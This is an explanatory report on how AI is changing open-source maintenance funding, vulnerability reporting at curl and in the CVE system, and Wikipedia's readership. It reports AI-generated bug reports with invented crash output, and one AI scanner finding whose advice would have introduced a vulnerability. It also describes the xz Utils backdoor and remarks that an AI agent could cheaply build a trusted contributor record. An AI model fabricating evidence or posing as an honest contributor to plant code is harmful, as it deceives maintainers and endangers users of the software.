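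Employers' staff time is the largest measured source of open-source funding. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024) surveyed organisations that contribute to open source, mostly technology companies, and got usable figures from 159 of them. Together they gave $1.7 billion a year, 86 percent of it as employees' working time and the rest as money. The report estimates that organisations worldwide give $7.7 billion a year. If 86 percent of that is also labour, it equals the work of about 77,000 full-time engineers at the survey's rate of $86,400 a year each.

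The total is rough, and the researchers put its plausible range at $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion. They adjusted for how many public code changes each organisation's employees make. If they had instead assumed that each of some 21,000 contributing organisations gave as much as the average respondent, the total would have been more than $225 billion, about the wage bill of every software developer in the United States. One respondent reported staff time worth $622 million, 43 percent of all the labour in the survey. Without that staff time, labour would still make up about 78 percent of the respondents' total.

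The survey does not show how much of the time is spent on checking rather than writing new features. It also leaves out volunteers' unpaid hours and what maintainers earn from their own customers.

Few organisations know how much they contribute to open source. Of 325 that described the kinds of contribution they make, only 20 percent answered a question about the total hours their employees spend on open source. A company that has never counted those hours can reduce them without noticing, for example by setting tighter deadlines or leaving a post vacant.

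### Tailwind CSS

Maintainers who rely on selling a product are in a weaker position. The best-known case is Tailwind CSS, a free package that web developers use to control how pages look. Its creator, Adam Wathan, runs Tailwind Labs, which sold ready-made page designs for a one-time payment of $299. Developers learned about the designs from the package's documentation.

In January 2026 Wathan wrote on GitHub that visits to Tailwind's documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue close to 80 percent, although Tailwind was more popular than ever (quoted in Willison 2026). AI assistants could now write Tailwind code, so developers had less need to open the documentation. Wathan was replying to a request for a version of it for language models, which he feared would reduce visits further. The company had just laid off three of its four engineers. The Decoder's *Tailwind's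 shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that this left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee.

Lost visits explain only part of the fall in revenue. Visits fell by 40 percent but revenue fell by 80 percent, so revenue per visit dropped by about two-thirds. AI may have caused some of that drop too, since an assistant can write the kind of page component that Tailwind sold. But Wathan gave other reasons in a podcast interview, Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* Developers were still discovering Tailwind when its revenue peaked in early 2023. By 2026 nearly all of them had heard of it, so there were fewer new customers, and existing customers had already paid for lifetime access. Free competitors had also appeared. Wathan called AI a big part of the story but not necessarily all of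 it.

Revenue fell by about $15,000 a month, and each month Wathan thought it had reached the bottom. A forecast late in 2025 showed that the company would run out of money to pay its staff within six or seven months.

Within two days of the news of Tailwind's layoffs, several technology companies promised money. They included the web-hosting company Vercel, Google's AI Studio and Lovable, whose AI builds websites with Tailwind, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. The top sponsorship tier costs $5,000 a month and buys a permanent logo on the homepage and faster bug fixes. About five sponsors at that price could pay for one engineer at the $250,000 to $300,000 that Tailwind had advertised. Sponsors already paid about $1 million a year before the layoffs, and some, such as Cursor, sold AI coding tools.

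Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us that sponsorship had since grown enough to cover all the company's expenses, partly because companies wanted the good publicity. Maintainers of little-known packages cannot expect the same response. Miklós Koren, an economist at Central European University, told InfoQ for its article *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* that popular libraries would keep finding sponsors but smaller projects were more likely to suffer.

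Tailwind Labs did not stay independent, even with its sponsors. In September 2026, Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (2026) that the team would move to Shopify, an e-commerce company. Developers were then installing the package more than 110 million times a week. The code remains free and the same people maintain it, but the company has stopped selling its paid products to new customers. Sales of page designs used to fund the maintainers' work, and Shopify now pays them instead. Shopify has a good reason to keep paying them because it builds its own products with Tailwind, but if it stops, they will have to rebuild a business that was already failing.

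### The Koren model

In January 2026, Koren and colleagues asked whether what happened to Tailwind could happen to all of open source. They built a mathematical model in which developers decide whether to start a project and whether to share it.

A developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be. Most packages turn out ordinary, and a few turn out excellent. The chance that a package is more than x times as good as the minimum is x<sup>−γ</sup>, so with γ = 3, one package in eight is more than twice as good as the minimum.

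The developer then decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost, τ, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep. Each user brings the developer a reward, π, which stands for everything from consulting leads to reputation. Better packages attract more users, and σ measures how readily users switch to them. With σ = 1.5, a package that is twice as good gets about 2.8 times as many users. Developers share only the packages that will attract enough users for the total reward to cover τ.

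The number of users is fixed, so all the shared packages compete for one fixed pot of rewards. With these parameters, the average shared package earns twice its sharing cost. If the pot is 100 and sharing a package costs 1, then 50 packages are shared.

Developers keep starting projects until the expected gain only just covers the cost of building one. Existing packages lower that cost because programmers build new software from old. The parameter β measures the strength of this effect. If β = 1/3, making existing packages 10 percent more useful cuts the cost of building a new one by about 3 percent.

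When a share v of use goes through AI, packages become easier to use by a factor of (1−v)<sup>−1/θ</sup>, where θ measures how easily people switch between using a package directly and using it through AI. But the reward per user falls from π to (1−v)π, because people who let an agent choose packages don't read the documentation, see the paid product or learn who the maintainer is.

Koren and colleagues give an example with v = 0.7 and θ = 3. Packages become about 49 percent more useful, which on its own lowers the cost of developing software by about 12 percent. But the reward per user falls by 70 percent, so the pot shrinks from 100 to 30 and there is room for 15 packages instead of 50. The number of projects that developers start is proportional to (1−v)<sup>1.125</sup>, so it falls by 74 percent.

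Users gain from ease of use and lose from having fewer packages to choose from, and the packages that remain are also slightly worse on average. Multiplying the three effects gives their overall welfare compared with before:

1.49 (ease of use) × 0.95 (quality) × 0.45 (variety) ≈ 0.64

This is a loss of about 36 percent. The saving in development costs disappears too, because a new package has fewer others to build on. It costs about 16 percent more to develop than before AI, by the same formulas.

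This result depends on users visiting less. In a version of the model where developers build software with AI but users still interact with the packages directly, the reward per user stays the same, and cheaper development leads to more projects.

| Change when v = 0.7 | Users and developers work through AI | Only developers use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | −74% | +16% |
| Packages shared | −70% | no change |
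| Average quality of shared packages | −5% | +5% |
| Users' welfare | −36% | +5% |

Koren and colleagues treat the right-hand column as the short run, before people who are not professional programmers start to build software through agents.

### How much income has to survive

AI makes development cheaper, so maintainers could earn a little less per user without reducing the number of projects. If 70 percent of users work through AI (v = 0.7), the reward per user can fall by at most 11 percent before the number of projects drops below its old level. To stay within that limit if those users bring in nothing, maintainers would have to get at least 84 percent of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as company contracts and foundation grants. The other 16 percent would fall by 70 percent, cutting total income per user by 11 percent.

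Alternatively, users who work through AI would have to bring in at least 84 percent as much money as direct users do. To raise that money, Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often their agents use each package. The companies' systems can already identify the packages an agent loads, so collecting the data would cost little. Getting competitors to agree would be harder, since a company that paid would have higher costs than one that did not. A payment for each use would also give AI companies a reason to steer their agents towards packages that charge nothing, or to have the agents write the code themselves.

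The 84 percent threshold is stricter than users need, because it is set to keep the number of new projects steady. By the same formulas, the reward per user could fall by up to 45 percent without leaving users worse off. At that point there would be 45 percent fewer packages, but AI would make the rest easier to use, by enough to compensate. Limiting the fall to 45 percent would require only about 35 percent of income to be independent of how people use the software, or each AI user to bring in about 35 cents for every dollar from a direct user.

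### How well the model fits

The model's bleakest result assumes that all of a maintainer's reward depends on direct contact with users. This was nearly true of Tailwind's paid products, but most of the support that Boysel and colleagues measured is employers' staff time, which does not depend on visits to a manual. Their 86 percent figure does not show that the 84 percent test is met, because the survey counted what organisations give and left out what maintainers earn through sales and reputation. Koren and colleagues believe that company and foundation funding falls well short of 84 percent in many parts of open source. The average also obscures the difference between packages that large companies maintain and the many that one person maintains alone.

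Many of the employers that pay engineers to work on shared code sell software, and they would have less money for this work if their customers used AI agents to build programs instead of buying them. Malo, Yu and Qiu's *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found mixed evidence of such a shift. Purchased software had gained a larger share of US investment, and installations of commercial products had grown. But in a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the software with agents. Nobody has measured how much spending that represents.

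Most of the model's parameters come from other settings. σ comes from a study of how the variety of video games affected console sales between 1994 and 2002, and β from estimates for technology firms. The 70 percent fall in shared packages follows directly from the assumption about rewards, so it doesn't depend on either parameter, but the loss to users does. If σ were 2.5 instead of 1.5 and nothing else changed, users would lose about 9 percent, not 36. However, the authors expect the true σ for open-source packages to be lower than 1.5, which would make the loss larger.

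They also hold the cost of sharing a package, τ, constant, although AI could change it. If AI halved τ while the pot shrank from 100 to 30, the pot could support 30 packages rather than 15. If many poor contributions doubled τ instead, it could support only seven or eight.

Developers have so far published more software. Malo and colleagues found that measures of public software creation rose sharply around early 2025, when coding agents arrived, though other causes may have contributed and many of the new projects may have no users. Established projects also received more code. Use of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, raised contributions to projects by 5.9 percent, according to *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*. This looks more like the right-hand column of the table than the left. Output could still decline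 later, because maintainers can go on for years after a project stops paying, as Tailwind's did.

The model's greatest limitation for studying oversight is its assumption that an unrewarding package disappears. In practice, when a maintainer gives up, the package usually stays online and people keep installing it. AI agents can also keep adding it to new programs, with nobody left to fix its faults. A fall in maintainers' income could therefore reduce checking without reducing the number of packages.

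### Which packages AI recommends

In the model, AI changes how people use a package but not which one they pick. Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, found that AI does influence the choice. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language popular with statisticians. In October 2021 the number of people with access to Copilot jumped from under 5,000 to about 100,000 in a month. Batikas tracked how the gap between the Python and R versions of 1,351 packages changed over 36 months.

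Downloads of the Python versions rose by about 10 percent relative to the R versions, and developers copied the code to work on it slightly more often. But projects came to depend on a narrower set of packages. Batikas measured this with the effective number of packages, which is how many equally popular packages would give the same spread of use. If nearly every project relies on the same package, the effective number is close to one. After Copilot, Python had about 28 fewer effective packages out of 961, a drop of 3 percent. Only the quarter of packages that already had the most dependent projects gained more, about one extra project every five months.

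This is probably because the AI suggests what is already popular. When Batikas had similar models complete real lines of code that load a package, the models suggested packages from that top quarter 2.33 times as often. The models had the same preference in R, but Copilot was not officially available there, and the established R packages made no such gains. Batikas also found no effect when he tested a false Copilot launch date one year earlier, and he found the same pattern when he compared the programming languages Rust and Haskell. These checks make it less likely that something else about Python in those years, such as the growth of machine learning, caused the change.

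A 3 percent drop is small, but Batikas considers it a lower bound. In 2021, Copilot only offered suggestions that a person could accept or reject, while a coding agent can add the package itself.

Batikas did not measure maintainers' income, but the result supports Koren's remark about small projects. The packages that gain users are the most likely to have corporate sponsors or a maintainer on a company payroll. A sponsor gains little from a new package with no users, and the package's author gets less of the reputation that might have led to a job. Some concentration could improve checking, because more people look at each popular package, but a fault they miss reaches more programs.

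### Who will keep paying for maintenance

The share of maintenance funding that AI puts at risk ranges from almost none to almost all. A package that salaried engineers maintain for their employer's own use loses little funding when documentation traffic falls. A small company that depends on sales to visitors can lose most of its revenue in three years, although Tailwind's decline was steeper than it would have been with subscriptions because it charged one-off prices.

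Developers already use AI in place of much of the documentation they used to read, and AI can write many of the components that maintainers sell. Developers also discuss packages less in public, as the collapse in questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow shows. Open-source work may be becoming less useful for impressing employers. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, found that after Copilot's launch, junior developers on the open-source projects of US listed companies moved towards more creative projects. Ye's explanation is that code AI could have written is weaker evidence of a developer's ability. Consulting on complicated systems is harder to replace, but maintainers still need potential clients to hear about them.

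Nobody has a legal duty to pay maintainers. Companies that rely on a package have a reason to keep it in good order, but each can hope that another will pay. Some do contribute, such as Sentry, which sells error-tracking software and raised its annual budget for maintainers and foundations from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026 (Miricioiu, 2026, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*). But ESLint, a free tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, closed its programme for paying contributors in November 2026 (Gooding, 2026, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*). Linux Foundation research found that 72 percent of businesses built on open source reported a net positive effect from AI, according to a headline linked from Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026). The research would have missed any company that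 AI had already put out of business.

AI reduces the work of maintaining software for some maintainers and increases it for others. In *AI made open source fun again* (2026), Balter describes reviving a neglected 15-year-old add-on for the publishing system WordPress by giving agents the routine work. Reviewing a change now takes Balter minutes instead of an evening, but Balter still chose what the agents worked on and read every change they made. Maintainers of popular projects also have to handle submissions from other people's agents. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) examined 294 widely used projects and found that proposed changes increased after 2025, while maintainers accepted a smaller share of them and resolved a smaller share of reported issues. The decline was sharpest among people who contributed only once. In response, some projects have stopped accepting contributions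 from outsiders, and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has stopped paying for reports of security faults. Refusing outside contributions saves maintainers hours of reading, but may also turn away a future maintainer.

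## Security reports, fixes and vulnerability records in open-source software

Maintainers can refuse code from strangers, but ignoring a report of a security flaw is risky, and checking one can take days.

### From report to fix

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use, for example to steal data or take control of a machine. curl, the data-transfer tool, runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained that finders report flaws privately to its security team, so that attackers don't learn of them before there is a fix. In September 2025 the team had seven experienced maintainers and received three or four reports a week. They usually replied within an hour, but deciding whether a claim was true could take several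 people several days. Most claims were not security problems. When one was, the team agreed a severity with the finder, from low to critical, and wrote a patch.

The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and many software makers and security firms can also issue numbers. The US standards agency, NIST, copies each record into its National Vulnerability Database within about an hour. NIST analysts then add details such as a severity score and the affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Security software uses these records to tell companies which programs to update.

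| Step | Who does it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Researchers, security firms, AI companies | Their employers, or a reward from the project |
| Checking and fixing it | Maintainers | Employers, support customers, or nobody |
| Issuing a CVE number | MITRE and other authorised bodies | US taxpayers and those bodies |
| Adding analysis | NIST | US taxpayers |
| Installing the fix | Each user | The user |

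Security firms pay for finding flaws because discoveries advertise their products, and companies pay staff to install fixes because a break-in would hurt them. No one has such a clear reason to pay for checking the reports and repairing the flaws, although the other steps are useless without this work.

### xz Utils and its one maintainer

xz Utils is a free package for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. Lasse Collin looked after it almost alone. In June 2022 Collin told users on the project's mailing list that long-term mental health problems had limited the work, and reminded them that it was an unpaid hobby. Several accounts, which may all have belonged to the attackers, had been complaining about slow progress and pressing for a new maintainer. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful changes since 2021, and Collin gradually gave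 this helper the authority to publish new versions.

In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz Utils containing a backdoor into computers that used it. The version had reached only test editions of the main Linux systems when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed while testing a database that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz Utils.

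Nobody had paid Collin to check the code. Microsoft employed Freund, who caught the attack, but he was not looking for one, and a slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for months. The case also shows why recruiting volunteers is a risky way to relieve overworked maintainers. Collin needed help, and the attackers won trust by supplying it. That took them more than two years of plausible work, which an AI agent could now do much more cheaply, so a long record of good contributions has become weaker evidence that a volunteer is honest.

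### The public records

NIST's analysts also fell behind on the public vulnerability records in February 2024, and thousands of new records soon lacked a severity score or a list of affected products. People could still read the descriptions, but security software that relied on the missing details could overlook the flaws. NIST hired a contractor, but said in March 2025 that the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen 32 percent in 2024.

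Submissions to NIST's vulnerability database rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*), and the number of new CVE records has since doubled again. NIST therefore receives about seven times as many records as in 2020. In August 2026 it asked the public 30 questions about how to automate the database.

The CVE list nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE disclosed that its government contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. CISA extended the contract by eleven months at the last minute. In the meantime, members of the programme's board had announced a non-profit that was ready to take over, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). Matt Hartman, then a senior CISA official, later said that the cause was contract administration, not a shortage of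 money. Either way, a mistake in one agency's paperwork could have halted a service that security teams around the world rely on.

MITRE still runs the CVE list and CISA still pays for it. In January 2026 the programme's board learned that there would be no new funding gap when the extension ended in March, and that plans ran well beyond that date. An amendment planned for the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials told Congress in August that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May 2025, but it is only a partial alternative because it also uses CVE numbers.

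In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the records' quality. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that the plan ignored the main problem. A large and growing share of new records lacks an identifier that software can read, so tools can't automatically match the flaw to a company's installed programs. Many experts had already criticised the programme as a single point of failure (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). A longer contract makes a lapse less likely but leaves the world dependent on one funder.

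### False reports at curl

Many projects offer bug bounties, which are payments for reports of real vulnerabilities, but their maintainers have to read every report, including the false ones. That was tolerable when a convincing false report took skill to write. AI chatbots could produce one in seconds, and the chance of a reward gave people a reason to send it.

Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examines one AI-generated report to curl, which named a faulty function that did not exist and included invented output as proof of a crash that never happened. According to InfoQ, about 20 percent of submissions were AI-generated by 2025, and only 5 percent of all submissions were valid, down from more than 15 percent earlier. curl closed its bounty at the end of January 2026, after paying out $86,000 over more than six years. That is roughly what one engineer costs for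 a year at the rate in the open-source funding survey, so the payouts were the smaller part of the expense.

Stenberg wrote in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that false reports had been practically gone since spring, although every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send guesses, but AI models also became better at finding real flaws. Models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test of this ability, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by the AI company Anthropic. Both changes came at about the same time, so it is unclear from curl's experience how much each one mattered.

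### Accurate reports take longer

Better reports did not reduce the work, because an accurate report can occupy a maintainer for hours or days, while a false one is often quick to reject. Stenberg's team stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July 2026 to rest (Linux.org.ru, 2026) and resumed on August 3. In one October week, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026, roughly twenty times the rate a year before. If each took only four hours, that week's reports would have kept seven people busy full time.

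From October 26, curl has asked people to post minor and medium flaws in public and keep only serious ones private. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below the serious level. The change lets outsiders help judge reports and check fixes, but also gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepted this risk in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), writing that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that the project had to act to survive.

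The curl team also considered dismissing every low-severity report. It can't, because the CVE programme has an appeals process, and somebody else could issue a CVE number for a real flaw that curl had declined to record. Some maintainers have another reason, which is that they sell support contracts for curl that promise secure releases. These customers pay for fixes that everyone else gets free, so the contracts create a cross-subsidy with an enforceable duty. Most open-source projects have no such arrangement.

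### Findings and fixes in 2026

The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records in 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's German article *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts had already passed the 96,000 that forecasters expected by the end of December. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new records to AI-assisted searching. Many of the flaws had existed for years before anyone looked closely enough, so the increase doesn't mean that programmers made twice as many mistakes this year.

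Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected companies and open-source projects access to a powerful model, Mythos, to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers itself and tracks them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who analysed the ledger as it stood on November 2.

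| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Validated but not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

About 4 percent of the flaws reported to maintainers were marked fixed. Anthropic claimed about 30,000 more findings that were not in the ledger. Between September 8 and November 2, its total grew by 11,813 while fixes rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

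The count of 217 understates the total number of repairs. VulnCheck found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, and maintainers normally publish such a record along with a fix. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. More than half of its entries became public after September 8, so many maintainers have probably had little time to act. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them in the ledger. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures for the ledger come from Anthropic.

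Even if the true number of fixes were five times as high, most reported flaws would still be open. Large companies can add staff to handle a flood of reports. Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws in its October 2026 update, BleepingComputer reported. Unpaid maintainers have to handle more reports in the same amount of spare time.

Anthropic also found more possible flaws than its staff could check. By October it had more than 29,000, and staff had checked only about 6,000. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects whose maintainers sign up. Anthropic pays for the computing, and the maintainers check the results themselves.

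### Can AI write the fixes?

AI could reduce maintainers' work if it fixed flaws as readily as it found them. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google staff reviewed each fix before sending it, so the company paid for part of the checking. But Google did not say how many fixes maintainers had rejected, and scoring a fix for a planted flaw with a known answer is easier than checking that a patch won't break anything for millions of users.

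curl offers a more direct test, although a small one. On November 5, 2026 OSS Scanner sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities, many with a suggested patch. The maintainers' verdicts are in Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix.

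Of the 45 findings that the service called vulnerabilities, 41 (91 percent) identified something wrong with the code, which is close to the 94.2 percent accuracy that Anthropic claims for its findings overall. The model notices faults well but is poor at judging whether they matter. curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Within two weeks the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems, a pace that few smaller projects could match. Stenberg nevertheless said that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

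Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw, so better patches would save relatively little time. If a report takes six hours to assess and one hour to fix, a perfect automatic patch would save a seventh of the work. AI that reliably separated dangerous flaws from harmless ones would save far more. AI could also help before code is released, and curl already uses it to analyse code and review changes. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that people should still supervise AI repairs to critical systems.

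### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck, which says that the share has held steady as the total has grown. Among flaws discovered with AI, the share was about 1 percent in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), and only two of Anthropic's 442 had been exploited by November. Stenberg's explanation, based on reports to curl, is that models often find strange combinations of settings that no real program would use. A backlog of such flaws is much less alarming than its size suggests.

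But if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4 percent, attackers would have used about 670 of the 48,150 flaws recorded in 2025 and nearly 1,400 of the 97,664 counted by mid-November 2026. Maintainers cannot tell in advance which flaws will be exploited, so they still have to assess all of them.

Attackers can also move faster than a small project's users. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for medical records. After VulnCheck published a batch of vulnerabilities in OpenEMR on November 8, attackers started exploiting five of them within 24 hours on VulnCheck's decoy systems, which recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days (Baines 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). A public record alerts users and attackers at the same time,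 and a clinic without technical staff is likely to act later than the attackers.

### Rising costs and weaker income

AI does not threaten the funding of the public vulnerability records, which comes from taxes and depends on CISA, NIST and Congress. AI did not cause the 2025 contract scare. Checking and fixing flaws is funded by the same payrolls, product sales and support contracts as other open-source maintenance, so the share of that funding exposed to AI again ranges from almost none to almost all.

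AI can already do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities, so there is less need to pay bounties for it. AI can write some of the fixes, but it judges severity badly, and maintainers remain responsible for releases. It may also replace some of the support that maintainers sell, because customers can ask a chatbot their technical questions first. Customers who mainly want a promise of secure releases have more reason to keep paying.

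Only some of those involved must fix flaws or pay for fixes. Open-source software normally comes with no promises, so volunteer maintainers can ignore a report, and so can the companies that use the package. Maintainers with support contracts must keep fixing flaws, and their customers must pay only until the contract ends. AI companies gain publicity from finding flaws in other people's code but don't have to fix them.

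Open-source code has become easier to scrutinize, but that scrutiny makes more work for maintainers. Newsrooms can use AI to read records they otherwise couldn't, and they decide how many to read. Maintainers can't choose how many accurate reports arrive, and each one adds work without adding income. Suppose support sales pay for 20 hours of maintenance a week, and four security reports arrive that take four hours each to check. The maintainer has four hours left for everything else. If the number of reports doubles while chatbots take away a quarter of the support income, checking them all would take 32 hours, but the maintainer would have only 15 paid hours. More than half of the reports would go unchecked, even if all of them were correct.

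## Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and commercial reference works

People who write reference works check statements that others repeat, much as open-source maintainers check code that others run. A good encyclopedia, question-and-answer site or legal digest records what is established on a subject and cites a source for each claim, so readers can check any they doubt.

This kind of checking works because the record is public. Wikipedia's editors have to cite a published source for any claim that others might dispute, and anyone can see who added the claim, remove it or argue against it on the article's discussion page. On Stack Overflow, programmers vote one another's answers up or down and post corrections beneath them. An AI answer often links to sources too, but usually only one person sees it, and even if they spot a mistake, the next person to ask may get the same one. Kim, Vitale and colleagues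 (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, point out that these private exchanges get no community scrutiny and aren't kept in a searchable archive.

Reference works also rely on other accountability institutions. Wikipedia cites journalism and academic research, so when a county loses its newspaper, editors lose their best source on that county.

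### How readers sustain Wikipedia

Wikipedia carries no advertising. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts it, raises most of its money from donations, largely through banners shown to readers. The foundation estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month. About 7.7 million people donated in 2023–24, or one for every 200 monthly readers, and about 273,000 people edit, or one for every 5,500.

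Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, writes in the personal essay *Wikipedia at 25* that most successful new editors start as readers who notice an error or a gap and click "edit". Henner adds that page views show existing editors that people read their work. The cross-subsidy therefore includes labour as well as money. Volunteers do the checking, and donations pay for the servers, engineers and lawyers they need.

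Search engines supplied many of these readers, but they also began answering questions with Wikipedia's own content. In 2012 Google began showing panels of facts, many of them from Wikipedia, beside its search results. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, who then led research at the Foundation, described a "paradox of reuse". As Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Good Question!*, the more useful a site's content is to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that writes it. Google's panels gave short facts, but AI can also answer much longer and more complicated questions.

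### How far traffic has fallen

In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views between March and August had been about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* reports that an apparent surge of readers from Brazil in May turned out to be bots. The Foundation found the fall only after it improved its bot filter and recounted the traffic for those six months. The true fall was smaller than 8 percent if disguised bots had also inflated the 2024 figures, and larger if the new filter still misses many bots, as Henner suspects.

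Other measures show a larger decline over a longer period. Henner cites Similarweb estimates that monthly visits fell by 23 percent, or more than 1.1 billion, between 2022 and 2025. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) report in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* that search's share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2025, and cite an analysis that attributes 96 percent of the lost visits to search. They also say that referrals from Google fell by 22 percent. That drop alone would have reduced search's share only to about 42 percent, so the figures probably come from different measurements.

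Estimates of Wikipedia's dependence on Google vary even more. The Foundation's draft plan says that nearly 90 percent of visitors have historically come through Google, while one of its engineers puts Google's share of incoming page views at 60 percent. The difference between counting visitors and counting page views could explain much of the gap. Someone who arrives from Google and then follows links to four more articles counts as one visitor from Google, but only one of their five page views came from Google.

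Some of the lost Google traffic may have a technical cause. According to the engineer's account, summarised in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025), Google stopped supporting separate web addresses for mobile pages, and Wikipedia was among the last sites it switched over, apparently in May 2024. Mobile readers coming from Google then had to wait for an extra redirect. Removing the separate addresses made mobile pages load 20 percent faster for these readers. The slowdown began in the same month that Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count the effects of both. The study that found a 15 percent loss at English Wikipedia from AI Overviews used other language editions as a comparison. Those editions had the same redirect, so this problem should affect the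 study's estimate less.

Henner doubts that AI is the main cause and blames younger people's habit of scrolling through fragments instead of searching. Page views across all Wikimedia sites fell 9 percent, from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users rose 83 percent. But if the 8 percent fall applied to the whole of 2025, the 2024 total was about 192 billion, almost the same as in 2016. Wikipedia's share of people's attention had been shrinking for years, but most of the fall in page views seems to be recent, which fits AI answers better than a gradual change in younger people's habits.

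### Have money and editors followed?

The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) opens by calling Wikipedia "in peril", partly because AI is drawing attention away from it. The Wikimedia Foundation's accounts do not yet show this peril.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, all Wikimedia sites | 194 billion (2016) | 177 billion (2025) | −9% |
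| New accounts per month | 317,000 (2016) | 202,000 (2025) | −36% |
| Edits | 2016 | 2025 | +37% |
| Foundation revenue, year to June | about $188 million (2024) | $208 million (2025) | about +11% |
| German donations passed to the Foundation | €9.7 million (2024) | €10.7 million (2025) | +10% |

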